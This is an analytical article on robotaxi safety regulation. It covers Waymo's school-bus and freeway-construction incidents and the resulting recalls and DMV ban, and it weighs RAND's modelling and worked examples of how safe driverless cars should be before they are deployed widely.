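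Waymo believed that its updated cars were already better than human drivers around school buses. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that the company also cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. But after reviewing how often people illegally pass school buses, Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to recall 3,067 vehicles.

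The next day, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also demanded video and internal analyses, and warned of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The count of encounters would let investigators calculate how often the cars make this particular mistake when they meet a stopped bus, which is much more informative than citations per mile.

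New software could not have prevented every later incident. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on January 12, 2026. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had its signals on. A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. If human drivers do this often, the Waymo fleet may well be better than they are, but wrong answers from remote staff are still a fault that the company can correct.

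On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden from the public and that, according to Waymo, its cars have received no citations since March. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed, and the query was still open in late November.

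### California's freeway ban

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began months before California acted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Some of the cars had not recognised the construction zone, and others had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

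Waymo restricted its freeway driving after both sets of incidents. In June it decided on a recall and began updating the software, and on June 25 it started returning to freeways. But its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

In three of the autumn incidents, cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter dates these to November 5 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but they may be the three incidents that Waymo's recall documents place on November 9. In the same period, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it.

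On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The ban applies to both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* blamed "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, and said they had continued despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. The DMV announced the ban on November 17, and Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets.

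In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo said that there was no collision on Route 101 and nobody was hurt. It also reported no injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, but 11 is too few to show that the risk of injury is low. If the incidents were independent, the chance of injury in each could be as high as about one in four. Waymo's published k of 5.6 for injury crashes doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because that comparison excludes freeways.

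On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but something then blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished correcting the police-direction problem on November 6, but at the end of the month it still had no fix for the freeway problem, and the DMV had given no date for ending the ban. Potter reports that the DMV first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

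### Do headlines cause regulation?

Journalists and regulators both pay attention to serious events, so heavy coverage doesn't necessarily cause the official action that follows it. The school-bus investigation is the clearest case of media influence, because NHTSA recorded that media reports had prompted it. But the press may have mattered more by informing the agency than by pressuring it, since there had been no crash and the crash-reporting rules did not apply.

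When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, the company told NHTSA the same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) cites the company's mandatory crash report, not the media, as the reason the agency opened an investigation. If companies also had to report serious traffic violations, NHTSA would depend less on someone happening to film the violations.

The evidence on whether publicity led to the freeway ban is ambiguous. Potter says the clip of the Waymo and the highway patrol spread widely before the ban became public on November 17. But the DMV had imposed the ban on November 11, and it is unclear how far the clip had spread by then. Highway patrol officers had also seen the incident themselves, so the DMV did not need the clip to find out about it. The DMV's main stated reason for the ban was the construction zones.

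Companies and regulators sometimes act before much publicity. Waymo finished correcting how its cars respond to police directions two weeks before it announced the recall. Its safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix construction incidents the day after most of them happened.

Heavy coverage is sometimes followed by no formal action against a company. Despite the outcry over KitKat, the San Francisco shop cat, none of Waymo's later recalls concerned animals. None concerned the Dallas crash of August 7, 2026, either. A week after that crash, CPUC staff approved a Waymo filing under California's rules for paid driverless rides (CPUC, 2026). The approval is only modest evidence that regulators can disregard news coverage, because staff had been considering the filing since January and the crash happened in another state.

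Elected officials may be more sensitive to publicity than safety agencies. Ducey could cite a disturbing video in his letter, while NHTSA has to show a defect and the DMV has to give grounds its regulations allow. Publicity could still affect which problems an agency investigates and how quickly, but it seems less likely to speed up new rules. San Francisco's fire department was complaining about robotaxis at emergency scenes by 2023, but California's rule on clearing them from an area came three years later.

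Better evidence would require news coverage that varied for reasons unrelated to how serious a crash was. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the American government was less likely to send aid when a disaster coincided with big news unrelated to the victims' needs, such as the Olympic Games. Researchers could similarly test whether NHTSA is slower to investigate robotaxi incidents that happen in busy news weeks. No such study appears to exist, and there have been so few robotaxi investigations that one could detect only a very large effect.

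## What a high or a low safety bar costs

Officials have taken robotaxis off the road for particular faults, so no official has yet had to decide how safe a fleet must be before it may expand. If the required k is too high, people will die in crashes that robotaxis would have prevented. If it is too low, robotaxis will kill people whom human drivers would not have killed, and the public may turn against the technology.

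### The case for an early start

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared three rules that would allow sales of driverless cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver (a k of 1.1, 4 or 10). The 75% rule is close to what the Tianjin respondents asked for.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the model behind the comparison. It doesn't forecast anything. The user supplies the assumptions:

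1. how fast driving would grow, and how the human death rate would change, without driverless cars;
2. when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread;
3. how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded;
4. how much extra driving they cause.

The number of lives saved each year is then the deaths expected without driverless cars, minus the deaths expected with them:

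deaths with driverless cars = human miles × human death rate + driverless miles × driverless death rate

Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 possible futures. Over the long term, the 10% rule saved the most lives under every combination of conditions they tried, often by more than half a million, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In the short term, it saved the most lives under nearly all of them.

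RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of these futures as examples:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer (k = 1.1) | about 90% safer (k = 10) |
| Time to reach 80% of US driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars save few lives while they are only 10% safer than human drivers. They save more lives overall than cars introduced later because they go on sale sooner and improve quickly. By 2040, they have been on sale for 20 years and have been about 90% safer than human drivers for the last five.

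This result depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when many people use them. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could save about as many lives only if the cars improved rapidly without wide use, which they thought implausible. Waymo's record makes it more plausible, because the company achieved an 82% reduction in injury crashes while driving fewer than one in 10,000 of the miles driven in America. Waymo still learned partly by carrying passengers on public roads, so a small service may provide much of the experience that Kalra and Groves expected from mass sales. But Waymo hasn't shown a similar reduction in deaths.

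RAND's researchers also had to assume that the public would not turn against the cars. Users of their model set in advance how fast the cars spread, so a terrible crash doesn't slow adoption unless the user builds that in. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the work.

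The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues more bluntly that demanding flawless machines while accepting deaths caused by human drivers "allows people to die" by slowing the adoption of safer cars. The number of deaths depends on the size of the fleet. If robotaxis did all American driving with a k of 5 for deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 29,000 more deaths. For a fleet of Waymo's present size, it would lead to about two. But holding back a small fleet may also delay its growth into a large one.

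A very high bar could also mean that driverless cars are never deployed. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that perfection might be unattainable, or too expensive for companies to pursue.

Air bags are a precedent for accepting an imperfect safety technology. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, cites estimates that air bags had killed 320 people by 2009 and that frontal air bags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Engineers made air bags safer while they were already in use. The analogy is imperfect because air bags mostly endangered people inside the car, while robotaxis also endanger pedestrians.

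### How likely would a backlash have to be?

Liu and colleagues accept that a lenient rule seems sensible for saving the most lives, but warn that it may backfire. Cars only slightly safer than human drivers would still have many crashes, and people might overreact and refuse to use them. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?*, the psychologist Azim Shariff asks what would happen if a driverless car killed a four-year-old in the back of her mother's car.

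An example shows how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose human drivers would go on causing 36,640 deaths a year, as in 2025. The example counts the lives saved over 30 years. Robotaxis' share of driving grows by two percentage points each year they are in service, the average pace in RAND's early-launch example. Their k is 2 today and will reach 5 in five years, whether or not anyone uses them.

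- **Early launch without a backlash.** Service starts today and continues for 30 years, saving 261,100 lives.
- **Early launch with a backlash.** After two years, a crash leads to an eight-year nationwide suspension. The fleet starts again from nothing in year 10, with a k of 5, and saves 118,000 lives.
- **Late launch.** Service starts in year 5 with a k of 5, and there is no suspension. This saves 183,200 lives.

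When k is constant over T years of service, the calculation is:

lives saved = 36,640 × 0.02 × T² ÷ 2 × (1 − 1/k)

Compared with a trouble-free early launch, waiting costs 77,900 lives and a suspension costs 143,100. The early and late launches save the same number of lives on average when the probability of a backlash is:

p = lives lost by waiting ÷ lives lost to a suspension = 77,900 ÷ 143,100 = 54%

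If a backlash is less likely than that, launching early saves more lives on average. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| The suspension lasts 3 years | over 100% |
| The suspension is permanent | 30% |
| The cars reach k = 5 in 2 years, so the wait is shorter | 23% |
| The cars reach k = 5 in 10 years, so the wait is longer | over 100% |
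| The late launch has a 20% risk of the same suspension | 71% |
| After a late launch, the fleet grows a third faster | 12% |
| The early cars are twice as dangerous as human drivers for five years | 49% |

"Over 100%" means that the early launch saves more lives even if a backlash is certain. The human death toll doesn't affect the break-even probability, because it changes every outcome in proportion. That probability depends mostly on how long the wait is compared with the setback from a suspension, and on whether people adopt safer cars faster, as RAND assumed in its late-launch example.

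The last row shows why total deaths can't be the only test. Without a suspension, those cars would kill about 9,200 more people than human drivers over their first five years, but the break-even probability barely changes because the fleet is still small. Deploying those cars would also make a backlash far more likely.

Nothing like an eight-year nationwide suspension has happened. Uber's and Cruise's suspensions each applied to one company, and Waymo kept growing. But those fleets were small, so their history is weak evidence of what would follow a crash involving a fleet that does a tenth of the country's driving.

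The example also assumes that waiting for a higher k prevents a suspension. Officials have usually acted over specific faults or missing information, which better average safety may not prevent. Some opposition isn't about crashes. *Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the GMB, a British union, called for robotaxis to be introduced more slowly, to allow time to plan for the effect on taxi drivers.

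### A margin for error

Koopman's tenfold margin allows for uncertainty in safety estimates, whether or not crashes anger the public. He told Science News that simulations can't include situations nobody has thought of. Suppose a company estimates from its tests that its cars crash 10% less often than human drivers, but the real crash rate is 50% higher than predicted. The cars would then crash 35% more often than human drivers. If the company had estimated that its cars were ten times as safe as human drivers (a k of 10), the same error would still leave them 6.7 times as safe.

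Kalra replied that reaching a k of 10 could take a long time and lead to many deaths. By 2026, Koopman was arguing that a fleet at least as safe on average as human drivers need not wait until it is safer, provided it meets his other constraints.

The surveys don't settle how large the margin should be, and Liu and his colleagues cautioned regulators against adopting their scheme directly.

### Extra miles

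Robotaxis could be safer per mile and still cause more crashes if they led to much more driving. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives the example of driverless cars that are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30%. Crashes would rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If driverless cars did all the driving, total crashes would fall only if k, the human crash rate per mile divided by the driverless rate, were greater than the new mileage divided by the old.

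The National Academies cite a 2019 estimate that a complete switch to privately owned automated cars would increase household driving by between 2% and 47%. If driving increased by 47%, cars that were 10% safer per mile would cause 32% more crashes. Cars that were five times as safe (k = 5) would still reduce crashes by 71%, compared with 80% if driving didn't increase. Extra driving is therefore a strong argument against the most lenient rule, but a much weaker one against cars that are five times as safe.

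Robotaxis face a higher hurdle than private cars because they drive so many miles empty. To reduce crashes overall, they need:

k > 1 ÷ (share of miles with a rider × share of those miles that replace human driving)

About 52% of Waymo's California miles have a rider. If every one of those miles replaced a mile in a private car, the robotaxis would need a k above 1.9 to reduce injuries overall. If only half did, they would need a k above 3.8. At Waymo's own k of 5.6 for injury crashes, the service reduces injuries if at least about a third of its rider miles replace human driving. At the more cautious estimate of 3.4, the share has to be at least about 56%. No one has measured the actual share. The required k is lower when a robotaxi replaces a human-driven taxi, because the taxi also travels empty between fares.

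Robotaxi trips that replace a bus or train journey do the most harm to safety, since public transport is safer than driving. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker (2026), in *The “Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete” Argument*, worries that many people in transport technology already assume robotaxis will make public transport irrelevant. If cities cut bus services on that assumption, people could lose a safer way to travel before robotaxis were cheap enough to replace it.

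However, a reader of Koopman's essay commented that new trips also have value to the people who take them. The reader added that strictly enforcing a 40 mph limit on interstate highways would also prevent crashes, but that society probably wouldn't accept it, and shouldn't.

### Saving lives without robotaxis

Some critics think the argument about k distracts from cheaper ways to prevent deaths. Zipper lists devices that stop drivers from speeding, limits on the size of SUVs, speed cameras, protected bike lanes, roundabouts and better public transport. He points out that Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Both cities are small enough that a year without such deaths is partly luck, but they also lowered speed limits and widened pavements. Writing on behalf of a local climate group, Hatlestad (2026) makes a similar case for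 San Diego in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*.

American roads also became much safer before robotaxis existed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Selling AI* notes that road deaths per person peaked in 1937. Scanlon and colleagues put the death rate at 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 and 1.20 in 2024, so human-driven travel became 2.8 times as safe per mile.

Conventional measures work on all traffic at once. If they cut road deaths by 10% from today, they would save about 36,600 lives in ten years. The early launch in the example above would save about 26,600, because robotaxis would still be doing only a fifth of the driving. Over 30 years, though, the conventional measures would save about 110,000 lives and robotaxis about 261,000. Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* forecasts a significant gain in safety only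 once driverless cars are common and affordable, probably in the 2040s to 2060s.

Zipper acknowledges that cities can both allow robotaxis and make streets safer, but he worries that politicians will use the promise of robotaxis as an excuse to put off unpopular changes such as narrowing roads. That is a good reason not to delay safer streets. It is a reason to delay robotaxis only if they take money or political attention away from the alternatives, since blocking them wouldn't make measures such as speed cameras more popular.

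### Testing, limited service and mass use

A single safety bar for all driverless cars would ignore how much the stakes change as a fleet grows. During testing with a safety driver, the cars replace almost no ordinary driving, so Slotkin's argument about lives lost to delay is weak. The benefit of testing is what engineers learn from it. The software doesn't yet need to be safer than people, because the safety driver can take over, but that driver has to supervise it reliably. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 showed that a company can lose public confidence even during testing.

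Koopman's margin matters most for a limited service without safety drivers, because at first regulators have only the company's prediction to rely on. They can limit the harm from a wrong prediction by keeping the fleet small. Over 200 million miles a year, cars twice as deadly as human drivers would cause about two extra deaths. At this scale, extra driving is a local problem, but a notorious crash could delay all later deployment.

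A limited service also produces the evidence needed to decide on mass use. According to Zipper, Koopman estimates that about two billion miles would allow a clear comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Starting from its June 2026 total, Waymo would reach two billion miles in about nine years at 200 million miles a year, or in a little over three if its yearly mileage doubled each year.

Setting the bar too high or too low would affect many more lives once robotaxis were in mass use. If they did a tenth of American driving, a k of 5 would save about 2,900 lives a year, while a k of 0.8 would cause about 900 more deaths. Regulators would need less margin for uncertainty by then, because they could ask for a measured death rate instead of a prediction. But they would have more reason to count the added deaths from extra driving and from passengers switching from buses, which could outweigh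 a small safety gain per mile.

Kalra asked whether driverless cars should be allowed on the road when they drive like teenagers, or only when they drive like professionals. Koopman suggests in a 2026 essay that the answer depends on how many driverless cars there are. Americans let 18-year-olds drive partly because 18-year-olds are a small share of drivers and soon improve. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous, even if no car had a fault that a recall could fix.
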